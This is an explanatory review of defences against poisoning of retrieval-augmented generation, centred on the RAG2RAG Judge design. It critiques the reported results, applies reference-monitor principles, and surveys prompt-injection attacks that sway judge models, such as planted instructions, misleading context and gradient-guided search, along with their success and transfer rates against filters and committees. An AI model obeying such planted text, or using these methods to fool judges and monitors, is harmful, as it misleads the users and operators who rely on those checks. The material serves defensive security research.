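| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, RAG2RAG | ASR, TrustRAG | F1, no defence | F1, RAG2RAG | F1, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
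| Silver noise (passages with partial answers) | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Conflict between passages | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Disguised advertising | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Denial of service | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

RAG2RAG had the lowest success rate on all four, while TrustRAG had slightly better F1 scores on two. F1 gains were small except against denial of service.

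Surprisingly, all seven rival defences made every attack more successful than it was with no defence. The filter based on vector length raised the success rate of disguised advertising from 0.19 to 0.50, although it had almost no effect on the English attacks. Liang and colleagues say that the rivals' simple rules and prompts can't capture complex, real-world risks. That could explain why a filter fails to help, but not why it more than doubles the success rate. Another possible explanation is a problem in adapting the filters to Chinese, which would make RAG2RAG's lead look larger than it is.

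### The speed comparison

To compare speed with protection, Liang and colleagues combined accuracy and ASR into one score,

performance = (ACC + 1 − ASR) / 2,

and plotted it against each defence's relative running time. The English averages give RAG2RAG (0.81 + 1 − 0.027) / 2 = 0.89 and TrustRAG (0.73 + 1 − 0.027) / 2 = 0.85. Liang and colleagues nevertheless write that TrustRAG had "the highest average performance", perhaps meaning the highest among existing defences. They also describe it as the slowest, and blame the clustering of passages.

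Zhou and colleagues got a different result when they timed 100 questions on Llama 3.1 8B. TrustRAG took 2.1 to 2.3 times as long as plain RAG, and RobustRAG took 11 to 12 times as long because it made 11 calls to the language model. TrustRAG with only its clustering stage took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as plain RAG, so most of the extra time came from the later calls to the model. The time axis in Liang and colleagues' chart ends at about 2.5, so a defence that is 11 times slower would not fit on it. Different hardware, or running RobustRAG's calls at the same time, might explain part of the difference.

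Liang and colleagues don't report how many seconds RAG2RAG itself took or how many rounds the Judge needed on average, so an operator can't tell from the chart how much longer a resident would wait for an answer about the pool's opening hours.

### Ablations that contradict the main results

Liang and colleagues ran two ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a system to find out what it contributes. They first removed the main retriever, so the generator answered from the Judge's output alone. They then removed the generator as well and had the Judge write the answer. The table shows their results beside averages calculated from the main experiments.

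| Configuration | English accuracy | English ASR | Chinese F1 | Chinese ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAG2RAG, average of main results | 0.81 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Full RAG2RAG, in the ablation results | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Without the main retriever | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Without the main retriever and generator | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| No defence, average of main results | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

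The first two rows should agree, since both describe the complete system, but only the English accuracy does. The main English results give an average success rate of

(0.15 + 0.18 + 0.01 + 0.01 + nine zeros) / 13 = 0.35 / 13 = 0.027,

and the ablation figure is ten times higher. A misplaced decimal point could explain this, but the same error would have to affect all three English ASR figures. If 0.27 were correct, RAG2RAG's combined performance score would be 0.77, below TrustRAG's 0.85. That would fit the remark about TrustRAG having the highest performance, though it isn't enough to decide which number is right.

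A misprint of this kind can't explain the Chinese figures. The main results average (0.50 + 0.47 + 0.52 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.54 for F1 and (0.16 + 0.07 + 0.12 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.10 for ASR, while the ablation results are 0.40 and 0.34 respectively. Taken at face value, the ablation figures are also worse than those with no defence. The ablations may have used different questions or settings, but Liang and colleagues don't mention any such difference or comment on the mismatch.

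The RAG2RAG paper concludes from its ablations that the main pipeline supplies useful answers while the Detective and Judge supply the protection. The loss of accuracy supports the claim about the main pipeline. The claim about protection has less support, because neither ablation removed the Detective, the Judge or the value source. We therefore don't know whether the value source had any effect on the scores.

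Liang and colleagues also added RAG2RAG to six more elaborate RAG systems and report that it lowered attack success in all of them. One of the six, FLARE, retrieves documents only when it needs them. Zhang and colleagues had already found that FLARE strongly resists these attacks because it often skips retrieval, so it was easier to protect.

### Why zero successful injections doesn't clear the Judge

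The injected commands in RSB instruct the generator to give a particular answer or to refuse. Zhang and colleagues assembled the attacks before RAG2RAG existed, for systems without a Judge. Liang and colleagues scored only the final answer.

A zero could therefore have several causes. The Judge might have detected the command and marked the passage as removed. The Detective might have ranked the passage too low for the Judge to see it, while general advice in the verdict was enough to steer the generator away from it. Or the command might have reached the Judge but had no effect because naming a certain actor has little to do with writing a risk assessment. Only the first would show that the Judge can detect an injection, and it wouldn't show that the Judge can resist one written to target it.

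An attacker who targeted the Judge would instead want it to accept the planted passage or reject a genuine one. The generator could then go wrong by following the Judge's advice. To measure this, researchers would have to check the Judge's verdicts. Liang and colleagues report no such test, and they didn't plant anything in the value source.

The formula for attack success in an undefended system had two parts, retrieval and a change in the answer. With a Judge, it becomes

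ASR = P(retrieved) × P(verdict fails to stop it, given retrieval) × P(answer changes, given both).

RSB measures the middle term only for texts whose writers did not try to affect it. This is static testing, in which researchers choose the attacks without considering the defence. An adaptive attacker would try to raise the middle term, and the warning from Ye and colleagues about near-perfect benchmark scores also applies here.

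Zhou and colleagues went a little further in testing TrustRAG. Its filter looks for planted texts that resemble each other, so they varied the texts' meaning, logic and style. The attacks' success rate stayed between 1% and 9%. This test is better evidence than a fixed set of attacks, but the designers of a defence have less reason than a real attacker to keep trying until it fails. Liang and colleagues published RAG2RAG's code, so other researchers could run both the adaptive test and the tests on the Judge.

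### What the success rate leaves out

A defence can stop some attacks and cause new errors. To separate these effects, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compare four answers to every question: with clean or poisoned retrieval, and with the defence off or on. Let P be the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer under poisoned retrieval, and J the share on which it introduces that answer. The net benefit is

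N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1,

where r_p0 and r_p1 are the rates of the attacker's answer under poisoned retrieval without and with the defence. They also measure the change under clean retrieval,

H = r_c1 − r_c0,

where a positive H means that the defence makes the attacker's answer more common even when the retriever has found nothing malicious.

The RAG2RAG experiments used a version of TrustRAG adapted to their own test system. They covered 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage per question. Without TrustRAG, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of these but introduced it into 20 others, so the net change, N, was zero. When no passages were planted, TrustRAG raised the count from 17 to 29, so the increase, H, was 12 percentage points.

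But these counts came from string matching, which records a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed cases themselves and confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the introductions. In the other 14, TrustRAG had mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer, the total fell from 35 without a defence to 11 with TrustRAG. This was the best result of any defence they tested, although string matching had shown no benefit from TrustRAG.

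In the same experiments, a simple instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased the number of responses endorsing the false answer from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. RAG2RAG's verdict is also advice to the generator, but it is much more specific than that instruction.

Where the attack success rate against RAG2RAG is zero, J must also be zero on the tested questions, because no response gave the attacker's answer. The 15% of PoisonedRAG attacks that still succeeded could be old failures, new ones or a mixture. RSB uses a language model as scorer, which should avoid the worst errors of string matching. Liang and colleagues report no separate test on unattacked questions, so how RAG2RAG behaves on them remains open.

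### The cost of filtering too strictly

Filters can keep attack success low by discarding many genuine passages. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, measured how often TrustRAG removed clean passages. Without an attack, the rate was 20.5% on Natural Questions, 33.1% on HotpotQA and 47.2% on MS-MARCO. Under attack, it rose to between 52% and 74%. TrustRAG caught nearly all the planted passages on Natural Questions, but its answers there were only 74.2% accurate without an attack.

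Cheng and colleagues were promoting a rival filter, so their figures for TrustRAG deserve some caution. But Zhou and colleagues' own figure is similar. They report that TrustRAG's first stage kept 85% of clean passages on Natural Questions, so it discarded 15%.

The two groups disagree more about the consequences. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on unattacked questions, TrustRAG raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions from 71% to 82%. TrustRAG's second stage can make up for a missing passage by using what the model already knows. But if the filter removed the council's page about the swimming pool, the model would probably have no other source for the closing time.

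The Phantom row in the English results comes closest to testing RAG2RAG without an attack, because Zhang and colleagues found that the retriever never selected Phantom's planted passages. Any loss of accuracy in that row therefore comes from the defence itself. RAG2RAG kept an accuracy of 0.99, the same as the undefended system, while TrustRAG fell to 0.82 and paraphrasing to 0.69.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only 100 mostly uncontroversial questions. A Judge trained on toxicity seems more likely to raise false alarms over medicine, drugs or the law, where a genuine passage can resemble a harmful one. Liang and colleagues don't report, for any subject, how often it marked genuine passages as removed.

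## Why the Judge becomes a new root of trust

Liang and colleagues added the Judge because a generator can't reliably tell a planted passage from a genuine one. But no component in RAG2RAG checks the Judge. If the Judge accepts the gym owner's review and rejects the council's page, only the generator can still catch the mistake, and the Judge was added because the generator is unreliable at this.

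### Trusted and trustworthy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *roots of trust* gives two definitions. The shorter is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The longer describes highly reliable hardware, firmware or software that performs specific, critical security functions and must be secure by design. The Judge fits the first definition, but whether it fits the second depends on how reliable it is.

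*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, a NIST guide (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), makes the same distinction with the words "trusted" and "trustworthy". A component is trusted when people believe, with or without good reason, that it will do what others expect of it. It is trustworthy when there is enough evidence to justify that belief, including evidence of how it behaves under attack. Calling the Judge trusted therefore describes its position in the system, not its quality.

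Ross and colleagues also hold that if a component relies on a checker to detect its faults, the checker must be at least as trustworthy as the component. In RAG2RAG, a Judge with seven billion parameters may be checking a much larger generator. A small model trained for one job could still be the better checker, but Liang and colleagues didn't compare how well the Judge and the generator resist injected text.

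### Anderson's three requirements

Security engineers have had a test for components in this position since the 1970s. The US Air Force commissioned a study of how people with different security clearances could safely share a computer. In the resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) concluded that keeping outsiders away was no longer enough, because the attacker could be a legitimate user running a hostile program. Someone who posts a false review on the town's website is similar to that user, because the site invites the public to contribute.

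The study's solution was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a table of permissions. The table might let one user read a file and another user change it. Anderson required the checking mechanism to always run, to be tamper-proof, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely. Ross and colleagues extend these requirements to any function that protects a system, so it is reasonable to apply them to the Judge.

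A reference monitor must be always invoked, meaning that it checks every access. RAG2RAG's Judge runs on every question, because every question starts both pipelines, but the main retriever can give the generator passages that the Judge never checks. Anderson found a comparable gap in a Honeywell computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check while carrying out tasks for the program. Ross and colleagues add that a control needs a way to make decisions and a way to enforce them. The Judge only makes decisions, and the generator can disregard them.

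**Tamper-proof.** Ross and colleagues apply this requirement to a mechanism and to the data it depends on. A reference monitor depends on a table of permissions that ordinary users can't edit. A hostile program can ask to open a file, but its request doesn't change the permissions. The Judge's weights may meet the requirement, since nobody can change them by posting a review. But the retrieved passages it depends on don't, because attackers may have written them, and the Judge reads them in the same sequence of tokens as its instructions.

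Anderson thought that existing machines could support a secure system for answering queries, provided that users could submit queries but not write programs. Text in a RAG system's documents can act as an instruction, so although the system looks like one that only answers queries, people who add documents can do something closer to programming it.

**Small enough to verify.** The Honeywell operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered too many to verify. The Judge has about seven billion parameters. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the program that runs a language model can be quite short. But the Judge's rule for reaching verdicts is in its parameters, where nobody can read it.

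A smaller Judge would still lack a specification. In a table of permissions, the relevant entry determines the right decision, but nobody has a complete statement of which passages are misleading. Testers therefore have nothing to verify the Judge against and can only try examples. Anderson also doubted the value of hiring teams to break into a system. If a team succeeds, it has found a flaw, but if it fails, the system's security remains unknown. By that standard, the zero success rates for prompt injection against RAG2RAG are weak evidence that the Judge is secure.

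These requirements are strict, and a human fact-checker would fail them too. A reference monitor decides whether a program may open a file, which is much easier than deciding whether a passage misleads. Because the Judge fails the requirements, an operator can't treat its verdict as a guarantee, though the Judge can still be useful.

### What the Judge depends on

According to NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page, a vulnerability in any underlying component can compromise the security mechanisms that rely on it. The table lists the components that RAG2RAG's protection depends on, based on an analysis of the published design. Liang and colleagues report attacking only one of these components, the knowledge base.

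| Component | Who can write to it | What fails if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | The operator and, in part, the public, including attackers | The generator and the Judge may both receive false passages |
| Value source (U) | Whoever updates it, which the paper doesn't specify | The Judge applies a false standard and may reject accurate passages |
| Detective | The developers of bge-m3, RAG2RAG's designers, and anyone who can replace the stored model | The Judge doesn't receive the passages it needs |
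| Judge's weights | The developers of Qwen-7B, RAG2RAG's designers, and anyone who can replace the stored model | The Judge reaches wrong verdicts from good evidence |
| Training data | RAG2RAG's designers and the creators of the 150 questions and their documents | The Detective and the Judge learn the wrong priorities |
| ChatGPT-4o, which wrote the training data | OpenAI | Its errors pass into both the Detective and the Judge |
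| Channel to the generator | The operator's developers, and the Judge, whose text fills it | The generator misses a correct verdict, or receives an attacker's words inside one |

The value source is the part of the Judge's evidence that attackers are not supposed to be able to change, so its safety depends on who can update it and how they check new material.

Both the Detective and the Judge learned from ChatGPT-4o's output, so a single weakness in ChatGPT-4o could affect both. Anderson recognised a similar problem with compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run. A compiler could insert a hidden "trap door" into security software, so he wanted developers either to certify their compilers or to check the output independently. Liang and colleagues describe no independent check of what ChatGPT-4o wrote. Even if that text contains nothing malicious, the Judge may have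 learned to accept a certain style of false claim if ChatGPT-4o tends to accept it.

Even a correct verdict can carry an attacker's words to a generator whose own retriever never selected them. In the abortion example, the Judge's verdict quotes the misleading claim to explain that it must be removed. Words quoted this way come with a warning, but they are also part of a message that the generator is supposed to trust. The Judge could avoid this by referring to passages by number.

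### Attackers can write to the Judge

The Judge has to read suspect passages to detect attackers' text in them, so that text reaches it by design. Adding a Judge therefore gives an attacker a second model to influence. Al Masoud and colleagues classify judge models both as possible targets of attacks and as instruments for carrying them out.

An attacker might also influence what evidence the Judge receives next. The Judge plans each further search, so a planted passage that changes what the Judge identifies as missing could steer the Detective towards more planted passages. This would be hard to notice, because searching for more evidence looks like careful behaviour.

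The Detective's ranking is vulnerable to the instrumental kind of attack because it puts warnings ahead of neutral facts, whether or not the warnings are true. Suppose a resident asks whether the town's pool is suitable for a toddler. The council's page gives the water temperature and the times of toddler sessions. The gym owner posts a review falsely claiming that several children fell ill after swimming there. If the Detective has learned this ranking well, it will place the false warning above the council's page.

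If the Detective passes on only three passages and the gym owner has posted three such warnings, the council's page may not reach the Judge. Even if the Judge reasons sensibly from the passages it receives, it could advise the generator not to recommend the pool. A further search might find the council's page, but the Detective would apply the same ranking again. The gym owner would have caused a needless refusal without using any hidden instruction.

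Putting warnings first is reasonable because missing a real one can be much worse than reading a false one. The published results also count somewhat against this concern, since none of the six attacks in RSB that aimed to cause refusals succeeded against RAG2RAG. But their planted texts weren't designed to exploit a ranking that favours warnings, so the results don't show how RAG2RAG would handle a false safety notice.

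### When the generator and the Judge fail together

If the generator always follows a correct verdict, an attack does harm only when it would mislead the generator and the Judge misses it:

P(harm) = P(generator misled) × P(Judge misses | generator misled).

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term covers only the attacks that would mislead the generator. Without a defence, black-box prompt injection in RSB succeeded on 94% of questions. At that rate, 940 of 1,000 attacks would mislead the generator. About 19 of those would do harm if the Judge missed 2% of them, compared with 470 if it missed 50%.

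Both miss rates are hypothetical, but the published results for PoisonedRAG give a rough idea of a real figure. RAG2RAG cut the success rate of the attack's black-box version from 62% to 15%, so about a quarter of the successful attacks still worked. This doesn't measure the Judge directly, because some of those attacks may have succeeded when the generator ignored a correct verdict.

Testing the Judge on its own can give a misleading miss rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 40 fool the generator and 20 fool the Judge, so the Judge's miss rate is 2%. If their failures are unrelated, we would expect 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 harmful answers. But if all 20 attacks that fool the Judge also fool the generator, there will be 20 harmful answers, 25 times as many. The Judge's miss rate is still 2% overall, but it is 50% on the 40 attacks that fool the generator.

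With the weaker generator, overlap alone can't explain a jump from 19 harmful answers to 470, because a Judge that misses 20 attacks can let through at most 20. For 470 to get through, it would have to miss at least 47% of all the attacks. That could happen if its designers measured the 2% miss rate on old attacks and a real attacker then wrote new ones to get past the Judge.

There are reasons to expect the two models to fail together. Both may read the same false passage and lack the fact that would expose it, such as the pool's real closing time. An attacker can also write text to influence both, especially if text that works on one tends to work on the other.

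Language models also share mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels of judge models choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors correlated. They converted the result into an effective number of independent judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If ρ is zero, n_eff equals n. If ρ is one, n_eff is one, because the other judges add nothing new. Their main panel of ten judges, made up of five open models with two styles of prompt each, had a ρ of 0.206. This gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges.

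Using better models as judges didn't stop them from making the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate on one dataset. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

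Adding more models and taking a vote may therefore help less than expected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably pick out the right answer. Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between ordinary language models and a different kind of judge model, although its data couldn't establish the cause.

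One finding by Hossain and colleagues favours RAG2RAG. Errors by leading models and by small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07 on the same dataset, so a small Judge might catch a large generator's mistakes that a second large model would repeat. The small models were much less accurate, though, at about 66% on average. RAG2RAG's Judge was also trained to imitate ChatGPT-4o, which could make its errors more like those of other OpenAI models. The experiments by Hossain and colleagues contained no planted documents, so they make correlated failure plausible but don't show how common it would be in an attacked RAG system.

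### Most alarms can be false

The opposite error, a false alarm, becomes important when attacks are rare. Suppose the town's assistant answers 100,000 questions, of which 100 are under attack. The Judge catches 98 of the attacks and wrongly raises an alarm on 5% of the other 99,900 questions, which is 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

98 / (98 + 4,995) = 98 / 5,093 ≈ 0.019,

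or about 2%. These figures are hypothetical too. A staff member who reviewed the alarms would read about 51 false ones for every real one, and would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

Catching the last two attacks would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but reducing the false alarm rate would raise it much more. At a rate of 0.1%, the Judge would raise about 100 false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms would be real. The share also depends on how common attacks are. If 1,000 of the 100,000 questions were under attack and the Judge still caught 98% of them, about 17% of alarms would be real at a 5% false alarm rate.

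A 5% false-alarm rate may be optimistic for sensitive subjects. Llama Guard 3's rate was about 43% in the test by Huang and colleagues. The Judge's verdict is advice, so a false alarm needn't block an answer, but it could still remove a useful fact or add an unnecessary warning.

### The case for a judge as one layer

Even a poor Judge can reduce harm. With the 50% miss rate, it would still stop 470 of the 940 attacks that would otherwise mislead the generator. Defenders of the design can also argue that no component has to be perfect if others can make up for its failures. Ross and colleagues recommend this approach, known as defence in depth, and advise using successive defences of different kinds rather than relying on a single one. On this view, Anderson's test sets the standard for a component on which a system's security entirely depends, and the Judge doesn't have to be one.

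This is a strong argument, but it depends on the operator keeping the other defences in place. Suppose the town decides that the Judge makes it safe to accept documents from many more people, and attacks rise from 1,000 to 3,000. If 94% of attacks would still succeed without a Judge, and the Judge misses half of those, 1,410 attacks would do harm, compared with 940 before the town had a Judge.

The harm that the Judge prevents must also outweigh the harm from its false alarms. In the example with 100,000 questions, assume again that 94% of the 100 attacks would mislead the generator and that the Judge catches 98% of those. It prevents about 92 harmful answers and raises 4,995 false alarms. If each false alarm deprives a resident of a useful answer, the Judge is worthwhile only if giving a harmful answer is at least 54 times as bad as withholding a useful one. That might be true for a question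 about a drug dose, but probably not for one about a swimming pool's closing time.

A narrower task would make a judge easier to test and to trust. Ross and colleagues recommend that each component do only what its function requires. RAG2RAG's Judge has several jobs. A narrower judge might only decide whether two passages disagree about a closing time. People could label thousands of examples with the right answer, and a wrong verdict would affect only that one question. Ordinary software could handle exact checks, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited document.

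The judge would also need different training from the generator, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Choosing models from different companies isn't enough, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 show. An operator could run the same attacks on the generator and the judge separately, then count how many fool both. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar for panels of judges, using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find shared mistakes. The test would have to include attacks written against both models to be informative about real attackers.

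Separate evidence may be the most important condition, because different training doesn't help if both models rely on the same false passage. The Judge's only separate evidence is the value source, which doesn't contain the pool's opening hours. To check them, the Judge would need something like direct access to the council's own timetable, which the public can't edit.

Finally, the extra layer must not hide its failures. Ross and colleagues warn that poorly designed layers of defence have concealed developing dangers from the people in charge. If the Judge silently discards the council's page, the resident sees only a fluent answer without it. Logging every passage the Judge marked as removed, with its source, would at least help the council's staff find the mistake.

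## Instructions planted to sway judge models

The gym owner could address a hidden line to the Judge instead of the generator, telling any model that checks the review to call it reliable. Liang and colleagues didn't test RAG2RAG against this kind of text.

Other researchers have measured how often such attacks work on judge models that grade translations, code and chatbot answers. Some of the attacks contain a direct command to the judge. Others add misleading context that makes the attacker's preferred verdict look like a natural part of the task. A third kind uses software to search for wording that changes the verdict, even if that wording makes little sense to a person.

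### JudgeDeceiver and other early attacks

According to Al Masoud and colleagues, JudgeDeceiver (2024) was the first prompt injection attack on judge models to use automated search. The judge picked the best of several responses, one of which came from the attacker. The search used the judge's gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust a model, to find text that made the judge choose the attacker's response. The attack succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases.

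Two existing defences missed at least 70% of these attacks. One was a perplexity filter. The other checked whether a model could still complete a simple task with a known answer after reading the suspect text.

JudgeDeceiver needs access to the judge's parameters, which an attacker has only if the judge is an open model. Raina and colleagues, also in 2024, avoided this requirement by searching for phrases on a small open model and then trying them on larger judges, including GPT-3.5. Phrases as short as four words raised the scores those judges gave. Judges that scored one text at a time were much easier to sway than judges that compared two.

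### Fifteen attacks on eight tasks

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 15 attacks on eight tasks, including translation, summarising, coding, mathematics and factual recall. The judge assessed each response with and without the attack. In one version of the test, it scored the response from 1 to 10, and in another it chose between the attacked response and a reference answer.

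The strongest attack combined several simple tricks, including a direct command. On translation, its average success rate across four judges was 94.55% when they gave scores and 51.06% when they compared answers.

The first figure needs care because of how Li and colleagues define success. For each response they calculate

iSDR = 0.1 × (s′ − s) − (e′ − e),

where s and s′ are the judge's scores before and after the attack, and e and e′ are automatic measures of the response's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the result is above zero. Suppose a translation scores 7 and has a measured quality of 0.80. The planted text lowers the quality to 0.60, but the judge still gives it 7. The result is 0 − (−0.20) = 0.20, so the attack counts as a success even though the score didn't rise.

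This rule is reasonable because a sound judge should have marked the damaged translation down. But it means the attacker didn't necessarily gain a higher score in 94.55% of cases.

The comparison figure, which is easier to interpret, is the share of trials in which the judge failed to choose the reference answer, with each pair shown in both orders. Choosing at random would fail 50% of the time, so under this attack the judges did about as well as chance. Some of those failures may be ordinary mistakes, because the measure doesn't subtract the errors judges make without an attack.

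The failure rate in comparisons varied widely by task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, it was 74.0% for code summaries, 69.6% for text summaries, 35.3% for translation, and between 28.3% and 30.9% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. Li and colleagues suggest that clear standards of correctness make a judge harder to sway. This supports giving a judge a narrow question with a checkable answer.

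Automated search worked less well in Li and colleagues' tests than in JudgeDeceiver. Attacks found by using a model's gradients or searching its vocabulary transferred poorly between judges. But Li and colleagues capped the number of search steps to limit computation, so an attacker who ran more steps might do better.

### The same judge with a different prompt

A judge's prompt template is the fixed wording around the text the judge assesses. Al Masoud and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with finding that the choice of template alone can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The current version of Li and colleagues' paper doesn't contain that figure, and its examples show larger shifts.

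One misleading-context attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.50% of the time with a short, plain template and 96.25% of the time with a longer one from a public benchmark, a gap of 59 points. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 6.67% of the time with the plain template and 73.33% of the time with one from Google, a gap of 67 points. For a single model and attack, changing the template can therefore shift the success rate by more than the claimed 40 points.

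Li and colleagues also tried to improve the template that had done so badly on Mistral-7B by changing one component at a time, such as the judging criteria or the output format. They tuned it against a single attack on Chinese-to-English translation. In tests on other language pairs, the attack's success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 96.25% to 14.17%.

This improvement is substantial and easy to make, but the attacks stayed the same after the template changed. An operator should also test a judge with the exact wording it will use, since a later edit could undo the result.

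### Five judges and the 73.8% result

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested five judges on four tasks. Two tasks involved human preferences and search results, one was a general benchmark for comparing models, and one was code review. Each task had 50 items, so each judge faced each attack 200 times. An attack succeeded if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or changed its choice between two answers.

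| Judge | Direct command | Misleading context | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

The highest rate, 73.8%, came from automated search against Gemma-3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. A plain command did nearly as well on that model, so an attacker would have gained little from the extra work of searching. On Llama-3.2-3B, the plain command did slightly better than search, although Maloyan and Namiot write that search was the best attack on every judge. A fourth attack, which put distracting text before the command, did worse than the command alone on all five judges.

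Many successful attacks moved a score without changing the verdict. The search attack changed the verdict 35.6% of the time on Gemma-3-4B and 53.7% of the time on the larger Gemma-3-27B, so the larger model was easier to defeat by this measure. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all attacks or only of the successful ones.

The 73.8% may also overstate what the writer of a planted document could achieve. Maloyan and Namiot tested attackers who could change only the text under assessment and attackers who could tamper with the judge's own instructions. Averaged over all judges and tasks, search succeeded 53.2% of the time for the first group and 68.5% for the second. The search column in the table averages 58.6%, which suggests that it mixes the two groups. The gym owner can post a review but can't edit the Judge's instructions, so the 53.2% is more relevant.

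The rates are also less precise than reported. The paper gives a margin of ±4.9 points for the 73.8% rate, but 200 independent trials would give about ±6.1 points.

### Attacks that work on more than one judge

An attacker may not know which judge a system uses, so it matters whether text that sways one judge will sway another. Maloyan and Namiot tested whether attacks that had succeeded on one judge also worked on others. Between open models, 50.5% to 62.6% of these attacks worked again. The table compares these transfer rates with the attacks' average success rate. "Proprietary" refers to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

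| Attack | Average on open judges | Transfer, open to open | Average on proprietary judges | Transfer, open to proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 61.4% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| Command after distracting text | 50.6% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| Misleading context | 61.0% | 61.0% | 39.9% | 32.5% |
| Automated search | 68.1% | 58.3% | 44.3% | 35.2% |

One text can work on several open models, which fits Maloyan and Namiot's conclusion that these models share common vulnerabilities. But the transfer rates don't suggest that open judges tend to fail on the same items. If they did, an attack that had already fooled one judge should fool another more often than average. For the first three attacks, the transfer rate between open judges is almost identical to the average success rate. The search attack did about ten points worse on a new judge, presumably because the search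 had adapted the text to the original one.

Taken at face value, these figures count slightly against the worry that two models will fail together. But they are averages, and the paper doesn't report how many items fooled both judges in a pair. The tests also never paired a judge with the generator it was meant to check.

An attacker with only a small open model could still use automated search to develop a text and expect it to work on GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus about a third of the time.

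### Defences that block attacks and damage ordinary judging

Maloyan and Namiot tested three filters that screened the text before the judge read it. The search attack got past a perplexity filter 58.4% of the time, a filter that looked for typical command phrases 63.7% of the time, and a small classifier trained on examples of attacks 67.5% of the time. It still got past all three combined 42.1% of the time.

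If the filters' misses were unrelated, the combined figure would have been much lower:

0.584 × 0.637 × 0.675 ≈ 0.25.

The filters therefore tended to miss the same attacks, even though they worked in different ways. The plain command was easier to catch and got past all three 18.5% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot don't report how often the filters flagged harmless text.

Li and colleagues did measure how much defences impair ordinary judging, using translation tasks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. In the table, "ordinary judging kept" means the share of harmless inputs accepted, for detectors, and how well the defence preserved the judge's scores on clean text, for the others.

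| Defence | Attack success that remained | Ordinary judging kept |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Perplexity filter on short windows of text | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Perplexity filter on the whole text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Structured separation of instructions and text | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 61.1% | 93.4% |
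| Warning in the judge's instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Repeating the task after the untrusted text | 63.8% | 92.2% |

The four defences that substantially reduced attacks also seriously damaged ordinary judging, while the four gentler ones had little or no effect on attacks. Li and colleagues consider the language model the best compromise, but it rejected a third of the harmless inputs. A town's assistant that used it to screen passages would lose many genuine council pages to stop a few planted reviews.

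### Committees of judges

Another defence is to ask several judges and take the majority vote or median score. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, the search attack succeeded against 26.8% of verdicts by a committee of five different models and 19.3% by a committee of seven. The plain command succeeded against 18.7% and 12.4%, respectively. Committees of models with different architectures did better than committees of models with the same architecture.

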